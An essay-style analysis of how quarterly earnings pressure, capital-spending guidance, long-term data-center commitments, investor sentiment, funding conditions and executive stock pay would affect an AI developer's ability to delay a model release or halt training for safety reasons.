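Both companies lose $1.5 billion of profit. The developer misses its revenue forecast by 16% and reports a loss. The parent's revenue is 2% below forecast, which analysts might attribute to a weak month for advertising or a change in exchange rates. They would notice the 5% fall in the parent's profit, but the parent could make up the whole amount by cutting its remaining costs by about 2%. The developer would have to cut its remaining costs by about 14% within the quarter, and it has already committed much of that money to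 computing.

The start date also matters. If the release was due halfway through the quarter, a 90-day delay takes about $1 billion from each of two quarters, leaving the developer 8% short of its original forecast in both. It can avoid a formal miss by lowering its guidance when it announces the delay, but the shares are then likely to fall that day instead.

### Alphabet and the Bard demonstration

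A delay may not show up in a listed parent's accounts, but the parent's investors may react to signs that it is falling behind long before it loses any revenue. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders told staff that they were being careful with a similar chatbot because wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

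An advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, the same day Google held a presentation in Paris that left many investors unimpressed. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.7%. Alphabet's shares fell another 4.4% the next day.

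Bard was not yet earning anything, and Alphabet's 2022 revenue was about $283 billion, so the next quarter's results cannot explain the fall in its share price. Investors seem to have feared that Google would eventually lose searches, and the advertising revenue from them, to Microsoft. A board that delays a model while a rival releases one could cause the same fear, even if the delay costs almost nothing in the current quarter.

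But investors were also reacting to a mistake that Google made while hurrying to catch up, and more careful checking would have caught it. The episode is therefore a warning against careless releases as well as late ones. By early April the shares were also back above their price before the mistake, so a chief executive who could wait two months had little to fear from the fall.

### What executives give up to meet a forecast

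Graham and colleagues asked executives about a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. The project was worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. If the company could take on the project and still exactly meet analysts' consensus earnings forecast, executives put the chance that it would go ahead at 80% on average. If the project would make a company that was on target miss by ten cents, the chance fell to 59%, and to 51% at technology companies.

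Executives whose companies gave a lot of earnings guidance were more cautious. If the project would cause an earnings miss, they put the chance of going ahead at 56%, compared with 64% among executives whose companies gave little or no guidance. A developer that wants to keep the option of a delay could therefore avoid forecasting revenue from models it has not finished testing.

In the survey, 78% of executives said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. A follow-up paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), concluded that companies destroy more value by striving to hit earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. Only about one in ten of the executives approached returned the questionnaire. Those who did might have described their behavior inaccurately, though they had little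 reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad.

Data on company spending support the same conclusion. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. Their data covered about 99,000 private firms, according to NYU Stern's *The Cost of Going Public*. The private firms invested substantially more than the listed ones and responded about four times as strongly to changes in their investment opportunities.

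Asker and colleagues also tested whether earnings pressure could explain the difference. If managers underinvest to make profits look better, the gap should be widest where share prices react most to earnings news. The researchers found this pattern, and they found no gap where prices did not react to earnings. This is the best evidence that the stock market itself changes behavior, but it may overstate the effect of listing on an AI developer. Owners run many private firms themselves, whereas Anthropic had outside investors hoping for a return long before its IPO.

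*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2015) examines a situation closer to Anthropic's. It compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The two groups might have differed for other reasons, so Bernstein used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some companies to withdraw, but a two-month fall should have little other effect on their research over the next five years.

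Bernstein found that going public reduced the novelty of a company's innovations by 40%, measured by how often later patents cited its own, but did not change the number of patents. Important inventors became more likely to leave. The companies bought technology from outside instead, and acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after the IPO. Bernstein found some support for the explanation that managers were protecting their careers, but the companies may also have used their new money to bring existing inventions to market. At a newly listed AI developer, a similar change could draw researchers away from safety work with no obvious product. But patents are a poor measure of such work, because developers can publish it or keep it secret.

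### Whether a pause is a long-term investment

The law professor Mark Roe thinks critics blame the stock market for too much. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if investors were as shortsighted as critics claim, American companies would not have kept increasing their research spending, and technology companies whose profits were far off would not have had such high share prices. If one listed company passes up a good project, a private company or a rival can take it on.

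Lucian Bebchuk, also of Harvard Law School, objects to the usual remedy of protecting directors from shareholders. With Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, he studied about 2,000 activist hedge fund campaigns from 1994 to 2007 and found no decline in the companies' operating performance over the following five years.

Investors' treatment of AI companies supports Roe's argument. They have let Alphabet and its rivals spend enormous sums on data centers that may take years to pay off, and buyers in Anthropic's IPO were paying largely for distant profits. Investors this patient would presumably accept a 90-day delay in releasing a model.

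But investors who are patient about spending may be less willing to accept a delay. They can measure a data center's results, such as the number of customers it serves, while the benefit of a delay is an accident that doesn't happen. The executives in the survey knew that their hypothetical project would return 16%, but no finance chief could tell analysts the return on delaying a release. Some of the benefit would also go to people outside the company. Roe's point about rivals doesn't help much here either, because a rival can build a factory that another company abandoned but can't make that company's model safer by delaying its own.

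A release delay is therefore like the long-term investments in these studies. It reduces revenue now to avoid a larger loss later. Because that benefit is harder to prove, the pressure against a delay is probably stronger than in the studies.

A training halt affects quarterly earnings differently from a release delay. In the survey, 80% of executives, and 90% of those at technology companies, said their companies might cut discretionary spending such as research to meet an earnings target. More than half said they might delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Postponing a training run does both. Costs fall immediately if the developer rents chips only as it needs them, and revenue doesn't suffer until later. An executive who cared only about the next earnings report might therefore welcome a short training halt but resist delaying the release of a finished model.

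### Half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of their quarterly ones. The form would require the same kinds of information as the quarterly reports but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*).

The SEC's semiannual reporting proposal has drawn more opposition than any other federal rule proposal, according to Zach's *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026). Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns against the proposal, counted more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The group expects the SEC to go ahead anyway. The commissioners would have to vote again on a final version, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Semiannual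 Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Half-yearly reports would make a short delay less noticeable. If the developer in the example released its model three months late and then sold it as planned, its revenue would be 8% below forecast for the half-year, compared with 16% for the quarter. The model would already be on sale by the time the developer reported its results. Even a training halt of four or five months could begin and end between two reports.

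The law firm Fenwick notes that companies would choose their reporting schedule once a year and could not change it partway through, so a developer could not switch to the new schedule just because a model had failed a test. Companies that switched could still announce results for the first and third quarters, and many probably would. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce as saying that companies might stay with quarterly reports because their investors want them or their peers use them.

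British experience suggests that dropping the quarterly reporting requirement would have little effect. The United Kingdom required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2017 that neither adopting nor dropping the rule significantly affected how much companies invested. They also found that fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. If Anthropic kept holding an earnings call every three months, analysts would keep asking when the next model was due.

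## Capital-spending guidance as a commitment to keep scaling

On the same earnings calls, finance chiefs forecast how much their companies will spend on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend at least $500 billion in 2026. These forecasts, known as capital-spending guidance, do not rule out a pause. Guidance is a weaker commitment than the contracts behind it, and even the contracts oblige a company only to pay for equipment, not to train new models on it.

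### The forecasts for 2026

Guidance is usually a range for the year, which the company updates with each quarter's results. Meta publishes it in a written outlook from its finance chief, while Alphabet gives it on the earnings call. The table's figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collected them from the companies' results. The July column includes any changes from April.

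| Company | Start of 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | To "increase significantly" |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | No figure yet |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | No figure yet |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its numbers may not cover the same twelve months as the others'. Alphabet's opening range was already more than double its 2025 spending, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fitzgerald expects these three companies and Amazon together to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

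The companies may lawfully change any of these numbers. Meta (2025) opened an earnings call by disclaiming any obligation to update its forward-looking statements, and Alphabet (2026) includes a similar disclaimer in its quarterly report, except for updates the law requires. A company that halted training could therefore lower its range at the next earnings call, and it would risk a fraud claim only if it repeated a range it no longer believed.

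A short halt might not require a company to change its guidance. Alphabet's range is $10 billion wide, so it could cut $10 billion from a plan to spend the maximum and still meet its forecast. Late deliveries also give companies a routine reason to spend less than they planned. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so to reach the bottom of its range it has to spend at least $49 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than it spent in the third.

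### Why a forecast is hard to take back

Chip makers, builders and power companies decide how much capacity to add based partly on their biggest customers' spending forecasts. If Alphabet cut its forecast during a training halt, a chip maker could offer the freed production to a rival. Alphabet might then have to wait for chips when it wanted to resume, so a six-month halt could delay its training by more than six months.

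Analysts use the spending forecast to estimate future costs and cloud revenue, since a cloud business can't rent out servers it hasn't built. A cut would lower both estimates. A large cut would also alert rivals, even if the company said nothing about its training runs.

Investors who supply new money are becoming more important. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter. Even with its enormous advertising business, Alphabet now depends partly on outside money, so a low share price or a high interest rate would cost it more than when profits covered all its spending.

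Alphabet's $80 billion capital raise of June 2026 grew to nearly $90 billion. Alphabet (2026) reported selling $20.5 billion of ordinary shares to the public and $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. It raised $19 billion from preferred shares that pay 6.25% a year and convert into ordinary shares in 2029. It also arranged to sell up to $40 billion of ordinary shares gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

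Alphabet told the buyers in June that it would use their money for "general corporate purposes", including AI infrastructure. That wording lets Alphabet spend the money on other things, so the buyers could not sue just because a pause left some of it unspent, though they might be less willing to buy next time. Bondholders have less reason to object to a pause, because they mainly want to be repaid, and spending less on chips leaves more cash to repay them. Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of June, so it could wait a long time before it needed to raise money from either group again.

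### What a pause could stop, and how fast

A company can cancel a plan much more easily than a contract, and it can recover money it has already spent only by selling what it bought. The table applies this to Alphabet, with contract figures from the company's October report as described in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

| Layer | Alphabet's position at the end of September 2026 | What a pause could stop |
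|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $132 billion of capital spending since January | Nothing |
| Commitments signed | $924.4 billion of purchases and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started | Some of it, over months or years and usually at a price |
| Plans only announced | The part of the increase expected in 2027 that is not yet under contract | All of it, at once |

The $924.4 billion, up from $811 billion three months earlier, is about four and a half times what Alphabet expects to spend on capital equipment in 2026. Most of it is for technical infrastructure and inventory. Not all of it is for training or running AI models, since it includes video rights and parts for AI systems that Google sells to other companies. Of the June total, $200.7 billion was short-term, so even if Alphabet had signed nothing new after June, it would have owed about as much over the following year as it plans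 to spend on capital equipment in all of 2026.

How easily Alphabet could reduce these bills depends on the contract. Its long-term supply agreements run mostly through 2030. It could ask suppliers to deliver later, or take the chips and resell them, which should be possible while chips are scarce. Its energy contracts last up to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it uses none, and to pay large fees for ending them early. The leases that had not started by June also last up to 26 years, and Alphabet can't cancel them, though it may be able to find other tenants.

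Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Under a typical backstop, Alphabet must step in if a data center's tenant stops paying. An industry-wide pause could make this expensive, because some tenants might depend on the AI boom to pay their rent. Alphabet would then be responsible for additional buildings when its own need for them had fallen. In its June report, Alphabet warned that defaults or trouble in the industry could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

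Meta has made similar long-term commitments. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected total cost of $41 billion. It has agreed to pay its share, about $8 billion, and to rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Meta would still owe this rent if training halted in 2027.

Only the plans depend on guidance, and a company can drop them in one earnings call. At the end of June, for instance, Alphabet expected to provide another $24.1 billion of backstops but had not settled the terms with the data center companies. A board that wanted to be able to pause could leave more of its expansion uncontracted for longer, or pay suppliers for the right to delay. Both would cost money, and a rival that committed earlier might get the chips first.

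### How a halt looks in the accounts

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, deducting part from each year's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Equipment that costs $100 billion produces a charge of $20 billion a year over five years, or $16.7 billion a year over six. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years. The charge continues while equipment is idle, because accounting rules don't treat a temporary stop as the end of an asset's life.

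Suppose a company starts using $100 billion of equipment in January 2027. It uses 60% of the equipment to serve customers, who pay $36 billion a year, and 40% to train new models, which brings in no revenue yet. Power, staff and maintenance cost $8 billion a year when all the equipment is running and $2 billion when it is all idle. The table compares a normal year with three kinds of year-long halt.

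| Use of the equipment | Revenue | Running costs | Profit with a five-year life | Profit with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | $36 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Program halt, everything idle | None | $2 billion | Loss of $22 billion | Loss of $18.7 billion |
| Training halt, training chips idle | $36 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.4 billion | $13.7 billion |
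| Training halt, half the training chips serve customers | $48 billion | $6.8 billion | $21.2 billion | $24.5 billion |

If a program halt also stops the sale of existing models, profit falls by $30 billion because the company loses the revenue that used to cover depreciation. The depreciation charge is the same as in a normal year. The company reports a $22 billion loss, but only the $2 billion of running costs leaves its bank account during the year, because it paid for the equipment earlier.

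Halting training would raise profit until customers moved to rivals with newer models. If the company leaves its training chips idle, it saves on power and at first keeps all its customers. If it can rent out half of those chips at the rate its other chips earn, it makes another $12 billion.

A long program halt can also force a company to book an impairment, or write-down, on its equipment. Under US accounting rules, a company must check for impairment when something, such as a major change in how it uses the equipment, suggests that it may not recover the equipment's recorded value. It adds up the cash it expects the equipment to produce over its remaining life. If the total is less than the recorded value, the company writes the equipment down to its market value.

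With a five-year life, the equipment in the example has a recorded value of $80 billion at the start of 2028. Each normal year brings in $28 billion of cash after running costs. If the company begins a program halt and expects it to last one year, the four remaining years should produce $82 billion, which is just enough to avoid an impairment. If it expects the halt to last two years, those four years should produce only $52 billion, and the company must then find out what the equipment would sell for. If the equipment would sell for $45 billion, the company books a loss of $35 billion, and its depreciation drops from $20 billion a year to about $11 billion.

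This gives executives an incentive to describe a halt as short. In the example, the $35 billion loss depends on how long they expect the halt to last, and a promise to resume within a year would avoid it. A listed parent is less exposed to this problem. Companies test for impairment on groups of assets that earn money together, and Google's servers support Search, YouTube and its cloud business as well as AI research. The cash from those businesses would probably cover the servers' recorded value even if Google DeepMind trained nothing for several years.

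Depreciation charges will nevertheless rise. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capital equipment but recorded only $13.6 billion in depreciation. Most of the cost of what it is building has not yet been deducted from its profits, and some of the buildings and chips are not yet in service. A company that halted its AI program in 2028 would therefore lose revenue just as these charges were rising quickly.

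### Whether the spending locks in training

Guidance would force a company to keep training frontier models only if it had no other good use for the equipment. Alphabet and Microsoft could use it in their large cloud businesses. When Alphabet gave its first forecast for 2026, its finance chief said most of the money would go toward computing for Google DeepMind and demand from cloud customers, according to SiliconANGLE. By October Google had contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue, Rijo reports, and it needs computing power to fulfill many of them. A training halt would free some computing power for those contracts, and Alphabet could keep its guidance unchanged.

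Meta has less outside demand to rely on, but it runs AI models in its own apps. In October it told investors that its Muse models were "very compute-intensive to run" and that it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until it does, running the existing models could use many of the chips that a halt would otherwise leave idle.

Equipment built for training is not perfectly suited to serving customers. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and a company that uses the same chips to answer customers' questions has paid for connections it doesn't fully need. A data center built far from customers, where power is cheap, may also suit training better than services that have to respond instantly. These mismatches make the equipment less profitable, but they rarely make it useless.

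A company might lose more on its equipment in an industry-wide pause than if it paused alone. A developer that stops training alone can rent out its spare chips because the market is short of them. If every developer stopped at once, they would all have spare chips, and rents could fall sharply.

The length of a pause matters even more. A few months is short compared with the six-year life of a server or contracts that run to 2030. A halt of several years would undermine the reason for much of the planned growth, because companies are building partly for models they have not trained yet. Alphabet told investors in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It raised its spending forecast on the same call. If Alphabet stopped such runs indefinitely, its finance chief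 would struggle to explain why spending should still rise significantly in 2027.

### Forecasts that companies have cut

Meta made the clearest large cut to its guidance. In October 2022 it told investors to expect $34–39 billion of capital spending in 2023. It lowered the top of the range in November, then cut the whole range to $30–33 billion in February 2023 and to $27–30 billion in July. It spent about $28 billion. During this period Meta redesigned its data centers, canceled several projects and wrote off about $1.3 billion of data center assets. Investors welcomed the change, and the shares nearly tripled in 2023.

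Meta also kept training models. It released Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July, the same month as one of the cuts. A company that can keep training after cutting its spending by billions can probably also maintain its spending during a halt in training.

Microsoft has made smaller adjustments without stopping its expansion. In April 2025 it put a $1 billion data center project in Ohio on hold, after analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was abandoning some leases. In October 2026 it cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

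These companies cut spending because they had found a cheaper design, no longer needed a site or could not get deliveries on time, and investors could see how each reason affected profits. A cut that followed a failed safety test would worry investors more, because they would doubt whether the company could sell its next model at all. So although Meta broke its guidance and did well, its experience is weak evidence of how investors would react to a cut made for safety reasons.

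## Whether investors who doubt AI spending would support a slowdown

Many investors think AI companies are spending too much, and a board that wanted to halt training for safety reasons might hope for their support. The board could announce the halt together with a cut in planned data centers, which would leave the company with more cash. If the skeptics then bought shares, the price might not fall, and executives would avoid most of the pressure of a falling price. Recent share prices offer some evidence that this could work, but investors have cared more about revenue than about spending restraint.

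### Altimeter's letter to Meta

Some of Meta's shareholders had asked for the cuts it made in 2023. The investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 24 October 2022. Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, complained of "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency", according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*. He wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, lower its yearly capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion and limit its investment in the metaverse, its virtual reality project. According to Silicon Canals' *Meta shareholder writes open letter to Zuckerberg; asks to slash jobs, investment*, these steps would double Meta's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, to $40 billion a year.

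Meta's shares had already lost more than 60% of their value that year, according to Botros (2022), and closed at about $130 on the day of the letter. Two days later Meta forecast higher spending for 2023, and the shares immediately fell by a quarter. They dropped below $90 in early November. Meta then announced 11,000 job cuts and began lowering its spending forecast. The shares jumped 23% to about $189 on 2 February 2023, after Meta cut the forecast again and announced a plan to buy back $40 billion of its shares. They ended 2023 at about $354.

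The cuts were not the only cause, because Meta's revenue also started growing again in 2023. Investors even tolerated Meta's metaverse losses, which rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion a year. Gerstner had wanted a smaller metaverse budget so that investors could concentrate on the main business and "the breakthroughs in AI", as quoted in Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022). He had not asked Meta to slow its AI work.

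### Share prices after spending news

The table shows how shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft moved after results that included news about AI spending. "After hours" means trading after the exchange closes. Prices in this trading often change by the next day.

| Results | Company | Spending news | Business news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | Raised its forecast | Revenue up 26% | Down 11% |
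| January 2026 | Microsoft | Spent more than investors expected | Cloud growth slowed | Down almost 10% |
| April 2026 | Alphabet | Announced more spending | Large cloud business | Up almost 7% after hours |
| April 2026 | Meta | Announced more spending | No cloud revenue | Down over 6% after hours |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Raised its forecast | Cloud revenue up 82% | Down over 7% |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Kept its plan | Cloud growth sped up | Up 15.5% |
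| July 2026 | Meta | Raised the bottom of its range | Profit below forecasts | Down 8% |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | Kept its 2026 forecast | Revenue and profit below forecasts | Down almost 13% |

Meta's stock drop in October 2025 was its steepest in three years. The company had raised only the low end of its 2025 capital spending forecast, from $66 billion to $70 billion, but warned that expenses would rise significantly in 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Meta’s AI spending spree triggers biggest stock drop since 2022*. Barchart also reports a $15.93 billion tax charge, which makes it harder to attribute the whole drop to AI spending.

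In January 2026, Microsoft beat analysts' forecasts, but its shares still had their worst day since March 2020, according to City AM's *US tech stocks slide as Microsoft rout sharpens AI spending doubts*. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Microsoft's executives that investors saw spending growing faster than expected and Azure, the company's cloud business, perhaps growing more slowly (Fortune, 2026).

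In April, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all announced billions of dollars of extra spending on the same evening, but only Meta's shares fell, while Microsoft's barely moved (Fortune (2026)). City AM's *Big Tech results* attributed the fall to investors losing patience with a company whose spending had brought in no cloud revenue. Alphabet had customers paying to use its data centers.

The best evidence for the hope that these investors would support a slowdown comes from July. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) report in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* that Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud business grew much faster than analysts had forecast. Its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since its 2004 IPO. Jason Lemire, a fund manager, told them that investors used to want more capital spending but "now it is the less the better". Apple,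 which mostly uses other companies' models instead of building its own data centers, gained 15% that month.

A week later, Microsoft's stock had its best day in nearly 18 years. Choe (2026), in *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008*, attributes the gain to strong cloud growth and the absence of a big increase in planned spending. Microsoft still planned to spend $190 billion in 2026, but an accounting change allowed it to report this as $175 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008*.

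Alphabet's share-price fall on 29 October was the worst in its history and erased about $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The analyst Jochen Stanzl concluded that the market punishes investment that a company's cash flow does not cover (trend.at, 2026, *Nasdaq unter Druck*). That is probably only part of the explanation, because Alphabet had spent about $4.4 billion less in the quarter than analysts expected (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*). Investors were also worried about search advertising, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and profit was far below forecasts, partly because of losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies.

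Microsoft, too, spent less than analysts had forecast that quarter, and Azure grew 48%. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after hours but edged lower the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers, did better. Its shares rose as much as 13% during trading on 28 October after it forecast lower capital spending in its 2029 financial year and limited new financing to $20 billion before 2030. But 罗's article also reports that Oracle expected its yearly revenue to grow from over $90 billion in its 2027 financial year to over $225 billion in 2030. A board that halted its AI program could offer investors lower spending, but it couldn't offer them that kind of growth.

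### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell repeatedly. On 22 October it lost 2.6%, which ABC News called "the latest shudder for AI stocks" (*How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). The worst day was 5 November, two days after Democrats won the midterm elections and voters in many states backed limits on data centers. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record. The broader S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

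Investors had been worrying for weeks about whether AI spending would pay off and whether smaller companies could keep borrowing, but on 5 November they feared a slowdown most. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading called slower data center construction "the real key theme", according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Other investors expected local opposition to make building permits harder to get.

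Companies that sell data center equipment or rent out chips lost the most. Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 17%, while Nebius, which rents out AI chips, fell 15%. Microsoft fell 3.6% and Alphabet 2.2%, less than the Nasdaq. Slower construction reduces Nvidia's sales but saves money for customers such as Alphabet, so Alphabet's shareholders had less to fear.

But many of Alphabet's shareholders also own Nvidia. If an index fund holds 5% of each company and Alphabet cancels $20 billion of orders for Nvidia's chips, the fund's share of the cash Alphabet saves is $1 billion, and so is its share of the sales Nvidia loses. The index fund would have much less reason to welcome the cut than a fund that owned only Alphabet.

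### What the skeptics want

Investors who doubt AI spending want it to earn a return sooner, which could lead them to accept a training halt but oppose a release delay. In January, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the company's newest AI chips. Microsoft had kept some for its own development work, according to The Daily Star's *Big Tech results show investor demand for payoffs from heavy AI spending*. An investor who disliked slow cloud growth would want Microsoft to rent those chips to customers, and a training halt would make that easier. But the same investor would want finished models on sale as soon as possible.

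Meta's investors could make a similar demand. After the company's shares fell in July, Zuckerberg suggested it might lease out computing power to raise revenue, according to Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026).

Safety work, such as testing models for danger, is also easy to cut when investors demand savings, because it brings in no revenue directly. Altimeter's proposed 20% cut in staff costs did not exempt it. In November 2023, near the end of what Zuckerberg called Meta's "year of efficiency", the company broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work, though it may have had reasons other than saving money.

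Skeptics also object much more to building data centers than to training models. In the earlier example of a company with $100 billion of equipment, leaving its training chips idle for a year saved only $2.4 billion in running costs. Canceling next year's construction would save far more, and the company could keep training on the chips it already had, as Meta did in 2023.

Less data center construction would eventually limit training, but the effect could be late and small. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity the US is expected to add in 2028. Suppose capacity would otherwise grow from 100 units to 150 that year. Losing 30% of the 50 new units would leave capacity at 135. If construction then returned to its planned pace, the industry would build the missing 15 units in less than four months.

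Skeptics' support can also disappear quickly. Before its July results, Microsoft's shares were nearly 30% below their October 2025 high. One quarter of strong revenue then led to their biggest one-day gain since 2008, even though Microsoft kept its spending plan. In 2025 the analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Soni and Sophia that strong core businesses would give AI companies "more time with investors". The doubters who considered buying Anthropic's shares in November wanted a lower price and evidence of faster revenue growth, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026).

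Investors who doubt AI spending would probably stop asking for restraint just as the safety case for it became stronger, because more capable models tend to bring in more revenue and may also be more dangerous. This is a serious problem for a board that relies on those investors to defend a pause.

The board would also take a risk by presenting a safety halt as ordinary cost-cutting. If it told investors it was saving money but left out the failed test that caused the halt, they could sue over the half-truth. If it disclosed the test, some skeptics might sell because they doubted the next model would ever earn anything.

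If a board took the narrower step of signing fewer contracts for chips and buildings to keep the option of a pause, skeptics would still support it for their own reasons.

### When the money runs out

Skeptics can slow AI development by refusing to lend or to buy new shares, even if no board chooses to pause. Borrowing became more expensive in 2026 because of inflation fears and the industry's huge need for cash, according to ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 15.5% on 14 October because investors feared it could not borrow cheaply enough to grow. By 5 November, insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $12.70 a year. Firmus, an Australian data center company, called off its IPO in October.

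A funding squeeze has an advantage over a pause by a single company because it slows many developers at once, so no board has to stop while every rival continues. But the squeeze does not affect all developers equally. Alphabet could draw on its large cash reserves, while a developer that depends on new investors might have to stop within months. The autumn squeeze did not stop every such developer, since Anthropic raised a record sum two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day.

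A developer that stops training for a year because it has run out of money would also be in a different position from one that stops because its model failed a safety test. The first developer would need cash, so it would lay off staff, rent out its chips and perhaps release a model before testing is complete. If an investor then offered $10 billion, the developer could restart training at once, with no better safeguards and possibly fewer people to run the tests.

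The second developer still has its staff and chips, and it can use the year to fix the fault and build better tests. It can also make restarting depend on the test results. By the end of the year, it may have safeguards to use on later models and share with other developers. But if it simply waits, it will restart with the same risks and a weaker competitive position.

A funding shortage can limit computing capacity for longer than a safety halt, because data centers that companies didn't build won't be available when funding returns. A safety halt leaves the equipment in place, so training can resume at full scale. But during a funding shortage, researchers can keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, and wealthy companies can buy chips cheaply from those that fail. After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, buyers acquired fiber-optic networks for a small fraction of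 their construction cost.

A funding shortage can also weaken existing safety promises. Meta's framework commits it to protecting its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this is "commercially practicable", and less protection would be practicable if cash were short. A board worried about this could set aside money for security and testing while funding was plentiful. It could also use a financial slowdown to agree on the conditions for its next training run, since the company gives up less by waiting when it can't afford to start one.

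## Executive pay tied to the share price and to AI milestones

When a pause lowers a company's share price, the executives who ordered it lose money too, because large companies pay their leaders mostly in stock. Few pay targets at the listed developers refer to AI, so an executive's main financial reason to avoid a pause is the value of the shares they already hold or expect to receive. Boards can also pay bonuses to encourage caution, but these are small compared with the stock.

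### What a 20% fall costs

Restricted shares "vest", or become the executive's to sell, once the executive has stayed at the company for a set time. Performance shares also take time to vest, but the number that vest depends on whether the company meets certain targets. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it pays off only if the market price is higher.

The table starts with $1 million of each when the share price is $100, then drops the price to $80.

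| Award | Value at $100 | Value at $80 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 restricted shares | $1 million | $800,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 performance shares, cut to 8,750 after the fall | $1 million | $700,000 | 30% |
| 50,000 options about to expire, exercise price $80 | $1 million | Nothing | 100% |

The performance shares lose more value because the executive gets fewer of them and each is worth less. Under the formula in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the number of shares depends on how the company's three-year return ranks against the rest of the S&P 500. A ranking between the 40th and 60th percentiles leaves the award unchanged, while a ranking at the 30th percentile reduces it to 87.5%. If every company's shares fell 20%, the ranking would stay the same and the executive would lose only 20% of the award's value.

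An option with years left keeps some value, because the price may recover. Under the standard Black-Scholes formula, a five-year option with an exercise price of $100 loses about 37% of its value when the share price falls from $100 to $80. (This assumes yearly volatility of 35% and an interest rate of 4%.)

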